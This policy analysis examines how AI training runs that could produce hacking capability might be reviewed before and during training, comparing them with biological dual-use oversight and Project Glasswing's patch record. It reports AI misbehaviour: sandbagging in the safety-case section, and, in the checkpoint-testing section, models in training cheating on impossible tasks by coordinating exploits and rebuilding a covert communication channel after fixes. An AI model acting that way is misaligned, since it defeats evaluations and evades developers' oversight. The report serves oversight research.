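Wallstreetcn reported in September that OpenAI would let third parties assess the safety of models during training and development. METR has also done retrospective reviews inside companies. It investigated the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face break-in, and in November it published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

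### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to National Law Review, they must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in the most urgent cases, and have a policy to protect employees who raise concerns. Developers publish a report on each new model when they release it and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models.

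Anthropic, which supported the law, argues that the law stops companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices when competition gets harder. That is a benefit, but a company can still choose weak practices or openly weaken strong ones.

**New York's RAISE Act** is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

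**European Union.** The AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. The Commission can hear about a training run before it ends, but the run does not need its approval.

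The developer must then assess and reduce the risks. The EU's code of practice lists cyber offence among four risks that every such developer should examine. Companies that sign the code send the Commission a report on the model around the time of its release. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules, including with fines and orders to restrict or withdraw a model.

| Check | When it applies | Can it stop the work? |
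|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety cases | Before a reinforcement learning run starts or continues | Yes, any senior reviewer can |
| Anthropic's 24-hour review | Before wide internal use | Yes, if the company's leaders act on it |
| AISI, CAISI and METR | Usually once there is a model to test | No |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly at release; summaries of internal risks at intervals | No, but the state can seek fines |
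| New York's RAISE Act | From 2027, through published safety rules and incident reports | No, but the state can seek fines |
| EU AI Act | Notice may come during training; the main report comes around release | Not before training; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the market |
| US biological review panel | Before a federal agency funds the experiment | It advises, and the agency decides |

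### The draft federal bill

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law requiring frontier developers to test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency with the power to act on them. The law would cover models with dangerous capabilities, and would also cover very large developers based on their revenue and spending.

Anthropic had been circulating a confidential AI safety bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the evaluators who test models would not have needed a licence. Some safety advocates wanted the government to have more power, and critics considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI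 safety bill after a safety backlash*).

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. If they had included SB 53, developers might have lost their existing duty to report incidents. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would be rewriting it.

The court test is the most important provision for training. Government lawyers would have to prove that catastrophe was imminent, perhaps from a model still improving and not yet used by any outsider. In biology, a "substantial risk" is enough to rule out federal funding. A high standard protects developers from arbitrary or politically motivated refusals, but it would make refusal before training very unlikely. If evaluators needed no licence, a developer might also be able to look for a lenient evaluator.

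### How does this compare with a biological review panel?

The new biological panel has no record yet, so the comparison is partly with a plan and partly with P3CO.

**Independence.** The biological panel is independent of the scientist but less independent of the government. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who make the final decisions run the company that wants the model. AI developers also decide which outsiders to invite and what to show them, much as NIH controlled referrals under P3CO. For its dissenting report, OpenAI makes one employee responsible for looking for faults, which should help, but that employee still depends on the company for a salary.

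A biological panel reviews the plan before a federal agency funds the experiment. OpenAI's safety cases come before reinforcement learning, but by then the model has finished its first stage of training, on text and code, and may already contain a good deal of knowledge about hacking. Most other checks begin later. But AI developers can pause a training run, test the model and decide whether to continue, while a virologist cannot always stop an experiment just before the virus becomes more dangerous.

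**Power to refuse.** The biological panel can only advise, and a scientist refused by the funding agency may still find private money. OpenAI's senior reviewers have more direct power, because each can stop a training run however it is funded. But they can also change the procedure, and nobody outside the company can make them use the veto. No US regulator has a comparable power to refuse a training run because of the hacking ability it might produce.

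Anthropic and OpenAI report more to the public than HHS did about its P3CO reviews of biological research. Both companies publish detailed test results and some of their mistakes, whereas HHS would not even reveal its reviewers' fields of expertise. OpenAI's September guidelines also call for public reports on serious model misbehaviour. But neither company regularly publishes how many training runs its reviewers have considered, changed or refused.

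### Would a 90-day review be too slow?

OpenAI decided that Astra was safe enough to release 25 days after its first warning about the model. By comparison, the biological panel's limit is 90 days.

Models would also improve during the review. At the rate AISI estimated in February, their cyber capabilities would grow by more than half in 90 days, so the reviewers' tests might be out of date by the time the review ended. Anthropic released Mythos 5 about two months after announcing Mythos Preview.

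Reviewing each new model at this speed would therefore cause serious delays, including for defenders who want to use it. But reviewers would not have to start over each time. Anthropic suggests one safety analysis could cover a broad category of models. A developer could also submit its plan while preparing the computers and training exercises, so part of the 90 days would pass before the run was ready to start.

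The plan could state how much hacking practice the model would get and which test results would require a pause. Reviewers would need to review the training again only if the developer changed the plan or the model reached one of those results. The 2026 biology policy similarly requires review before funding and a halt if the danger grows.

A short pause is possible, since OpenAI stopped some of its most important training for two weeks, and held back the largest run for longer, though no law required it to. The company said this caused great cost and delay. A 90-day limit would probably work for a few of the largest runs if the review started early, but not for every version of a model or every change to its exercises.

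### Can outsiders review what companies keep secret?

METR's work at Anthropic shows that outside reviewers can check a company's claims about its models if the company gives them access. For its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR had access to internal data. It concluded that the models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also found that Anthropic's own risk report from August had understated the acceleration, which it could hardly have discovered from the published documents alone.

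Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might have helped other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the central question.

Anthropic's rules for compulsory reviews partly address this problem. The company may withhold information from reviewers only if sharing it would be illegal or would endanger Anthropic's legal rights. Reviewers also comment publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable. They cannot have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic says it will avoid organisations whose success depends entirely on continuing to work with it and similar companies.

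Reviewers may find it difficult to stay independent of the companies they review. There are few experienced evaluators, and most of them need access to the leading companies' models. An evaluator that publishes harsh criticism might worry about losing that access, even if no company ever threatens to withdraw it. A government reviewer with a legal right to enter would be less dependent, but it would have to protect the training records from theft and hire people who could understand them. If the task were only to count the hacking exercises, an inspector could read the records in the company's offices without taking copies.

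## Can risky training be identified in advance?

Even an inspector who could read every training record would need a rule for choosing which runs to examine. In biology, US policy bases that choice on a prediction. The virologist with the bird flu proposal must judge, before growing anything, whether the virus might become resistant to the drug. An AI developer can predict some things about a training run precisely, such as how much computing it will use, but it is much harder to predict whether the finished model will be able to break into a bank's computers.

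A rule could apply based on the subjects or data in the training, the developer's purpose, the amount of computing, or the model's ability as measured by tests. Three hypothetical training runs show where each of these triggers works and where it fails.

- In the coding run, a company trains a large general model to write and repair software, using 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations. It includes no hacking exercises, but some of the training text comes from the web and contains old exploits.
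- In the exploit run, a security firm takes a mid-sized open-weight model and trains it on browser flaws by reinforcement learning. A program rewards only working exploits. The run takes 10²⁴ operations, and the firm wants to find flaws in its clients' software before criminals do.
- In the tuning run, a company has a finished model that writes exploits well but refuses most requests for them. A few thousand examples and 10²¹ operations make it refuse less, and only vetted defenders will get the new version. Assume that the tuning adds no skill. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* describes as a limited preview for security professionals, is a real model of roughly this kind.

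### A list of forbidden subjects or data

The old rules on dual-use research of concern (DURC) began with a list of 15 agents, which a scientist could check in a minute. A similar list for AI might restrict training on exploit code, malware and accounts of break-ins.

Code for a cyberattack often looks like ordinary code. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI*, a 2024 study from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that at many stages of an attack, the text or code that would help a hacker closely resembled what a model would write for a harmless task. For example, a script that copies files to another computer could be used for backup or theft. The study looked at what models produce, but anyone sorting training data would have the same difficulty.

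If the list covered every text about exploits, the coding run would need review, as would nearly every model trained on the web. The coding run would not need review if the list covered only material collected for hacking practice. The exploit run might not need review under either version, because reinforcement learning does not require examples of exploits. The firm can supply a browser and a checking program, and the model will find exploits by trial and error. The tuning run would probably need review because it uses examples of security requests, although it adds no skill.

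### The developer's purpose

Biology rules have long covered research meant to produce a dangerous result, whether or not it is likely to succeed. *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) applied to research that "aims to produce" a listed effect, and the 2026 policy covers research that "seeks" one. An AI developer knows the purpose of a training run before it starts, so a rule based on purpose would not require a forecast. Such a rule would cover the exploit run immediately but miss the coding run. It would also have missed Mythos Preview if Anthropic is right that the model's hacking ability was a by-product.

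A developer could disguise the purpose of a training run more easily than what its checking program rewards. The security firm, for example, could describe the exploit run as research into software reliability. A rule could therefore cover any run in which the program gives credit for a working exploit or for unauthorised access, which an inspector could confirm by reading the program. The rule would need a minimum number or share of such exercises so that a few security problems among a million programming tasks would not trigger it.

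An exemption for defensive work would remove most of the rule's effect. The exploit run and the tuning run are both meant to help defenders, but anyone who stole the weights could use either model to attack.

### Computing power and the revoked US rule

Developers can estimate how much computation a training run will need before it starts. A common approximation is six operations per weight for each token of training text. A model with one trillion weights that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations.

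President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used a figure of this kind. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of weights that was very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health (Federal Register, 2023). One such task was automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws in many kinds of target. A model that could easily be modified to reach that level also counted, and safeguards against misuse did not exempt a model.

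Nobody can tell before training whether a model will fit that description, so the order used the amount of training computation as a proxy. Until the Commerce Department chose other criteria, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. The order set no lower threshold for security data, which would have been much harder to define than DNA sequences.

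Companies did not need permission to train, but they had to tell the government about planned training, how they protected the model weights, and the results of safety tests, including tests of whether a model could find software flaws and write exploits.

The department surveyed companies in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have required companies to report each quarter any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they planned for the next six months, and to answer the department's follow-up questions within 30 days. The department's legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, so it justified the rule largely by the needs of military suppliers, though it also sought information about dangerous capabilities. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters,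 and that virtually every model in use fell below the model threshold.

The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a collection of AI laws and policies. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). There is therefore no record of a permanent rule in operation to show whether it would have identified the right training runs.

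It would have given the government up to six months' notice of the coding run, without anyone having to judge how dangerous the model might become. It would have missed the exploit run, which uses 1% of the threshold. The order and the proposed rule seem to differ on the tuning run. The proposed rule counted fine-tuning as training but applied the threshold to each run, and the tuning run's 10²¹ operations are far below it. The order referred to the computing used to train the model, so it might have covered a lightly tuned version of a very large model.

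*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, questioned the use of computing thresholds. The main problem with these thresholds is that narrow training can teach a dangerous skill with little computation, as the exploit run illustrates. A fixed threshold also goes out of date. As computing gets cheaper, a growing number of harmless models cross it, while better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations.

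### Measured ability

The current US approach is based on what a model can do. Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in June 2026, calls for classified tests of cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask about a model still in development, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a licensing requirement.

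Test results reflect the actual danger more closely than size or purpose does, and they could eventually cover the model from any of the three runs. But this trigger cannot work before training starts, because there is no model to test. The order also leaves "advanced cyber capabilities" undefined. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the definition to emerge from the classified process, which makes it hard for developers to tell whether a model is covered. Even if the company planning the coding run forecast its model's ability perfectly, it might still not know whether the model would exceed the limit.

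Some secrecy about the test helps, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on it. The Congressional Research Service is more concerned that major developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, or that the review might be too short to find the risks.

### Which tests catch which runs?

To apply the biological wording, suppose that the dangerous result is a model that can write working exploits for widely used, well-protected software.

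The 2012 policy defined DURC by what people could reasonably anticipate "based on current understanding", and understanding of AI has changed quickly. In 2024 DFRLab found that language models did not appear to outperform existing tools at discovering flaws. A reviewer who relied on this finding could reasonably have cleared the coding run. After Mythos Preview, that reviewer would have to expect the coding run, and the training planned for almost any other leading model, to result in a model that can produce exploits. The exploit run meets the test at either date because of its aim. The tuning run produces something that people could misuse, but it is unclear whether making an existing skill easier to use counts as a new effect.

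Under the 2026 wording, the coding run qualifies if it carries a "substantial risk of achieving" the dangerous result. It probably does if the company's previous model could already write some exploits. If that model couldn't, the run might belong in the "potential" category, which requires outside review. The exploit run qualifies regardless of its chance of success if the consequences could be serious enough, which in biology would rule out federal funding. Copying the policy word for word could therefore block a small defensive project and allow a general run that produces a model that is much better at hacking.

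A capability threshold covers the coding run and the exploit run only after someone tests a partly trained model and it scores high enough. The model in the tuning run reached the threshold before tuning began.

| Test | Coding run | Exploit run | Tuning run |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of restricted data | Only if the list covers most web text | Not if the model finds exploits by trial and error | Probably |
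| Purpose | No | Yes | Only if the rule covers access as well as skill |
| More than 10²⁶ operations | Yes, before it starts | No | Not under the 2024 proposal; perhaps under the 2023 order |
| "Reasonably anticipated" (2012) | Probably not in 2024; yes in 2026 | Yes | Unclear |
| "Substantial risk of achieving" (2026) | Depends largely on the previous model | Yes, because the firm seeks the result | Probably not |
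| Capability threshold | Once a test shows that the model has reached it | Once a test shows that the model has reached it | Yes, but the model reached it earlier |

A government could combine two of these triggers and require notice of any run that is very large or that rewards working exploits. It would then learn of the coding run and the exploit run before they started. Developers would also have to report many harmless runs, which is tolerable if they only have to send a notice but burdensome if every notice leads to a 90-day review. Neither trigger suits the tuning run, because the skill already exists and the question is who may use it.

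### Could trends replace prediction?

Developers can use small training runs to predict a large model's loss, its average error in predicting text. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), such extrapolation fails for individual capabilities, which may appear suddenly. Because loss is averaged over all kinds of text, it can fall smoothly while one rare skill, such as writing exploits, goes from useless to reliable.

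Another approach is to extend the trend in hacking tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubles every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it doubles every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate by the research firm Lyptus of 5.7 months since 2024. At these rates, the length would grow by a factor of 1.7, 2.4 or 2.1, respectively, over the six months' notice in the proposed US rule. If a threshold were two doublings away, models would reach it in about 16, 9 or 11 months.

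AISI's February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still beat the trend, and they came close to solving every task in the test, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours. AISI describes its fitted curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and concludes that the evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

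Trends are more useful to developers who are behind, because the leading developer has no earlier example to compare its model with. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight model it had tested trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months in cyber capability. A company trying to match last winter's best general model should expect its model to have similar hacking skills.

### Testing during the run

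Developers can test checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training, and stop if the model becomes too capable. This is safer than relying on the original plan, but the tests have to be frequent because a safe result for one checkpoint may not hold for the next. After its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint that took over the simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier one.

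Suppose the company tests the model after each tenth of the coding run. It will pause training if the model succeeds on at least 20% of exploit exercises, and it considers 50% dangerous. Scores of 2%, 5%, 11% and 23% would trigger the pause in time, but if the scores were 2%, 3%, 4% and 60%, the model would already have passed the danger level when the company paused. The second pattern is plausible in reinforcement learning because a model may improve quickly after its first successes.

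Researchers are trying to predict such jumps. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports forecasts of when an ability would appear in experimental training runs. The method was fixed in advance and tested on 10 new runs of a kind it had not been fitted to. In all 10, the ability appeared within the predicted range of times. The method also raised no false alarms in 18 runs designed so that the ability could never appear. These results are encouraging, but zero false alarms in 18 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 15%. The method has also not yet been shown to work on a leading model, which a developer cannot afford to train dozens of times for practice.

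*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that measurements taken during training predicted reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, with a ROC-AUC of 0.82. Given one run that will show reward hacking and one that will not, the predictor ranks the first as more likely to do so 82% of the time. That is accurate enough to decide which runs to watch closely, but not to rule out reward hacking in a run.

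A warning is useful only if the developer acts on it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a timeline of the Hugging Face break-in. Weeks before the break-in, OpenAI accidentally gave models in training some impossible tasks. The models used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat, although nobody had told them to hack. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, and within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel. The danger was visible during training, though no plan for the run would have mentioned it.

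Biology policy has never relied on proposals alone. In 2012 the US government told agencies to check progress reports as well, and to count how many current projects they had identified as dual-use research of concern (DURC) from each of the two sources. An AI regulator could similarly count how many dangerous training runs were identified from plans and how many from checkpoint tests. If most were found only in checkpoint tests, reviewers should spend less time on plans and more on monitoring.

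### What do hacking tests measure?

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) disputes the assumption behind capability thresholds that a higher score means more danger. A test can show that a model is able to do something harmful, but the risk also depends on how often attackers would use that ability and how much damage they would cause. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that cuts their costs, lets them reach many victims at once, requires little expertise or gets past existing defences.

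Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Language models write fluent phishing emails, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reports in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another count of attacks dropped suddenly when a free domain name service closed. Writing the emails may therefore never have been what limited the criminals, though Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that slow adoption of language models could also explain the figures.

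Lukošiūtė and Swanda then wrote 100 realistic technical requests that an attacker might make and tried them on three leading models of 2024. The models complied with at least 90% of the requests and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. They still rated the risk as moderate, because the user needed some skill and the answers mostly sped up known techniques.

That rating is out of date for models that can carry out an attack themselves. By the same criteria, these models are more dangerous because they require less expertise from the user and can attack many targets at once. The general argument still holds, since two models could write the same number of exploits, one for obsolete programs and the other for a browser that billions of people use.

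Lukošiūtė and Swanda also discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so broad testing is valuable as an early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. The objection seems stronger for decisions about training. A test score can justify a closer look without proof that harm will follow, but a ban should require much stronger evidence.

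That evidence could come from what CSIS calls the distance to harm. Testers would compare what a particular attacker could achieve with and without the model, given the attacker's existing money, skills and access. For the exploit run, they might give novices and professional hackers the same browser and see how much the model helped each group.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that large studies of this kind can take months, while models advance from week to week. It suggests using past studies to estimate a new model's effect from its benchmark scores, and running new human trials only for spot checks or when the estimate passes a limit. The scores that best predict help with hacking may differ from those that predict help with biological weapons. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes instructions for a language model to act as an expert and estimate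 how AI would affect cybercrime. The instructions include the line "Historically you have been overconfident." These estimates take little effort to produce, but they are hard to check against actual crime.

### Can a developer show that a model lacks the ability?

A developer could try to prove that a model is safe instead of predicting its dangers. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) sets out how such an argument might work for hacking.

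1. Choose the easiest ways to cause serious harm. One example is a technically minded person without security training who uses the model to attack critical infrastructure.
2. Select exercises that represent the necessary skills, with one set for finding flaws and another for exploiting them.
3. Show that this person, with the model's help, performs worse than an apprentice in cybersecurity.
4. Show that the testers tried hard enough, for example by giving the model tools and fine-tuning it on similar exercises.

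If the model doesn't help with the easiest attacks, it is unlikely to help much with harder ones. The template also lists ways this argument could fail. A developer eager to release a model might choose exercises the model does badly on. State hackers might have better training examples than the testers do. The model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Completely new kinds of attack might not resemble any of the exercises, so Goemans and colleagues would have developers watch for them after release.

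In 2024 developers still relied largely on arguments of this kind. Developers of the strongest models can no longer do so, because models such as Mythos Preview and Astra have clearly passed the apprentice's level. The template was also meant for release decisions, although Goemans and colleagues expected later safety cases to help decide whether to start or continue training.

This argument would not help much with any of the three hypothetical runs. The company behind the coding run has no finished model to test, the exploit run succeeds only if its model gains hacking ability, and the model in the tuning run already has that ability. The argument better suits smaller projects. The developer of a small translation model, for example, has good grounds for an exemption from review if larger models with similar training cannot solve the easiest hacking exercises.

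## Do the benefits to defenders outweigh the risks?

If a model can clearly write exploits, its developer can defend it only by arguing that it does more good than harm. Biologists had the same argument over the H5N1 ferret experiments and tried to settle it with numbers. Both sides used the same accident reports, yet their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than 30 million. Software provides more data, because people find, patch and exploit flaws every day. The records so far suggest that defenders gain most when they can fix their own software quickly, and that AI finds flaws in software maintained by volunteers much faster than the volunteers can fix them.

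### Two estimates of an accidental pandemic

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied the probability of an accident by the number of people it might kill. In US laboratories that handled dangerous pathogens, four workers at biosafety level 3 had caught infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, a 0.2% chance per laboratory per year. Models of flu outbreaks gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start an outbreak nobody could contain. These figures imply a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory works with a potential pandemic virus.

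Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and a new strain might kill 1% to 60% of those it infected. The paper gives a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, though its lowest inputs multiply to about 17 million. It puts the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, averaged over many years, nearly all of which would have no deaths.

Ron Fouchier, who led the other ferret study at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, thought these figures ignored the precautions in laboratories like that one. Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, lowered the estimate step by step:

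- None of the four infections involved a virus, so the rate for viruses was below one in 70,000 worker-years.
- Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs made an infection at least 10 times less likely.
- Vaccination prevented 65% of the remaining infections, and prompt antiviral treatment prevented 80% of those still left.
- A vaccinated and treated worker would give off 100 times less virus.
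- Quarantine would cut the worker's contacts from about 100 people to one at most.
- A virus adapted to ferrets would spread half as well between people.

For a laboratory with ten workers, Fouchier calculated that an infection would spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | At least 0.2% | Below 0.0001% |
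| Chance that the infection then spreads | 5% to 60% | Below 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Chance of both per laboratory-year | 0.01% to 0.1% | Below 1 in 33 billion |

Three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s, multiply to 100,000. Without them, Fouchier's method gives one escape about every 330,000 years. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how well each precaution worked and called the factor of 10 an assumption.

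In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called that factor arbitrary. They also pointed out that having no virus infections in 2,044 laboratory-years does not prove the rate is close to zero. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15%, which is hardly lower than their own figure. Laboratories in China, Singapore, Russia, Taiwan and the United Kingdom had reported accidental virus infections.

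Their best objection is that multiplying the reductions together assumes each precaution works regardless of the others. But if a worker does not notice an exposure, nobody gives the antiviral drug or orders the quarantine. In three accidents that the CDC had recently reported, staff who believed dangerous material was harmless took it out of a secure laboratory, so the laboratory's cabinets could not protect the people who received it.

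Fouchier was right that risk estimates should account for a well-equipped laboratory's precautions, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed. But his figure of 33 billion years requires far more confidence in those precautions than the accident record supports.

### Did the research lead to vaccines or better surveillance?

Lipsitch and Inglesby argued for comparing an experiment's benefits with what the same money would achieve in other flu research or in public health. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis from 2016, describes this as assessing the "marginal benefits" over safer approaches, a test that even a useful experiment could fail.

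Supporters mainly hoped to improve surveillance by watching for the same mutations in wild viruses. According to Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply, CDC experts said they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding such mutations there, and had used similar markers to judge the threat from H7N9.

Officials used the results, but it is unclear whether the results improved their decisions. Nobody has identified a pandemic flu strain before it caused a pandemic, so there is no successful prediction to check the method against. The virus behind the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning mutations.

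*Ferrets as Models for Influenza Virus Transmission Studies and Pandemic Risk Assessments*, by Belser, Barclay and colleagues, notes that two official tools for assessing pandemic risk, including one from the World Health Organization, use how well a virus spreads between ferrets as a factor. This is evidence that ferret tests are useful, but scientists can run them on viruses from nature without first making a virus more dangerous.

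The evidence on vaccines is no clearer. Fouchier cited papers on how the experiments had helped choose viruses for vaccines. Lipsitch and Inglesby had already noted in a 2014 paper that some countries were stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the ferret studies, and they saw no effect on preparations afterwards. More than a decade later, the experts GAO interviewed were still evenly divided.

Fouchier's argument that strains made in ferrets might not spread well between people lowers the estimated risk, but it has to be applied to the benefits too. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered a case in which only a quarter of these strains were dangerous to humans. The risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, but three out of four warnings based on the strains would be false.

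### The case for teaching AI to hack

Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders need AI agents that can attack. Their argument, from February 2026, has five steps:

1. Skilled hackers are scarce. Attackers have therefore saved tailored attacks for valuable targets and used cruder automated tools on everyone else.
2. AI agents remove this limit, because they can try thousands of systems at little extra cost.
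3. Safeguards built into models will not stop determined attackers, who can retrain an open-weight model or develop their own.
4. Attacks by AI agents are therefore inevitable.
5. Defenders who only look for flaws cannot predict how attackers will use them. They need agents that carry out realistic attacks in a safe environment.

The second step is mainly about cost. Suppose a successful break-in earns a criminal $1,000. If each attempt takes $5,000 of expert labour, the criminal loses money even when it succeeds. But if an agent can make an attempt for $2, the criminal profits as long as more than one attempt in 500 succeeds. An agent that usually fails could therefore do a lot of damage to small organisations that weren't worth a skilled hacker's time.

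Ament and colleagues obtained Firefox exploits from an open-weight model, which supports the third step. The fourth step is stronger than the argument requires. Even if such attacks are bound to happen, it matters whether they start this month or next year, because defenders can use the time to patch.

The fifth step has a good precedent in penetration testing, but it may not require special training. In early 2026 the best published result on CyberGym, which tests whether AI can reproduce known flaws, was 28.9%, according to Zhuo and colleagues. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models now find over 85% of the flaws in CyberGym. If general models keep improving like this, a model trained specifically to attack would have to find flaws that they miss to justify its training.

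Zhuo and colleagues propose confining offensive agents to audited cyber ranges and passing their findings to agents that can only defend. They also propose that developers test each version of an offensive agent and assign it to a tier that determines where it can run and who can use it.

This plan is hard to reconcile with the third step of the argument. The paper argues that restricting access fails because closed models leak and outsiders build their own, yet its tiers also restrict access. If the most capable offensive agent leaked, attackers would get a tool trained specifically to carry out attacks.

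One objection the paper considers is that training an AI to be an expert hacker is difficult, because good examples of complex attacks are scarce and agents handle specialist tools badly. The authors accept this and call for more research. Another objection is that criminals may avoid unreliable AI. The authors reply that phishing kits were unreliable at first and still became profitable. They also think it would be risky to count on AI progress slowing down.

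But they do not discuss what happens if defenders find more flaws than they can fix. They expect better discovery to speed up patching.

### What did Project Glasswing fix?

Project Glasswing is the largest public test of that expectation. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 to let selected organisations use Mythos Preview on important software. The launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The maintainers have fixed the flaw.

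Companies that searched their own software found many flaws. A May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), states that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model. A browser maker has the code, paid staff and a way to send updates to users, so it can act on what the model finds.

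Outsiders cannot check most of the partners' results. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the lack of detail a big problem and was puzzled that so few flaws had patches. Records are better for open-source software, where Anthropic searches the code and volunteers often have to fix the flaws. A post on the security mailing-list site Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

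| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of bugs with a patch doubled, but the number without one almost tripled. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the nearly 38,000 candidate bugs. They confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed as real, including duplicates and bugs the maintainers do not plan to fix.

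Some of the 4,458 reports do not describe dangerous flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without independent checks, so some will be wrong. Maintainers had received other reports too recently to respond, and Anthropic does not hear about every patch.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic also counts flaws whose maintainers released a patch without replying. Anthropic's figure of 629 is the better measure of how much safer software became. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, but even 629 patches is few compared with 5,087 reports.

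VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws whose discovery it could attribute to Anthropic. Most may have been of little use to criminals, or patches may have arrived in time. A better test would compare these flaws with similar ones that nobody had reported.

Maintainers have to spend time on mistaken reports. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Some maintainers of other projects asked Anthropic to slow down.

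Companies patched flaws much faster in their own code. In three weeks, customers used Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool, to patch over 2,100 flaws. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which was already generally available, not on Mythos Preview. Companies could therefore fix many flaws without the strongest hacking model, so only the additional fixes that Mythos Preview makes possible should count as its benefit.

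Besides offering free use of its models, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Some of the free use may have gone towards writing patches, but people still have to check them. If their time is the main limit, the next million dollars would probably do more good paying maintainers than funding more scanning.

### How quickly can AI turn a patch into an attack?

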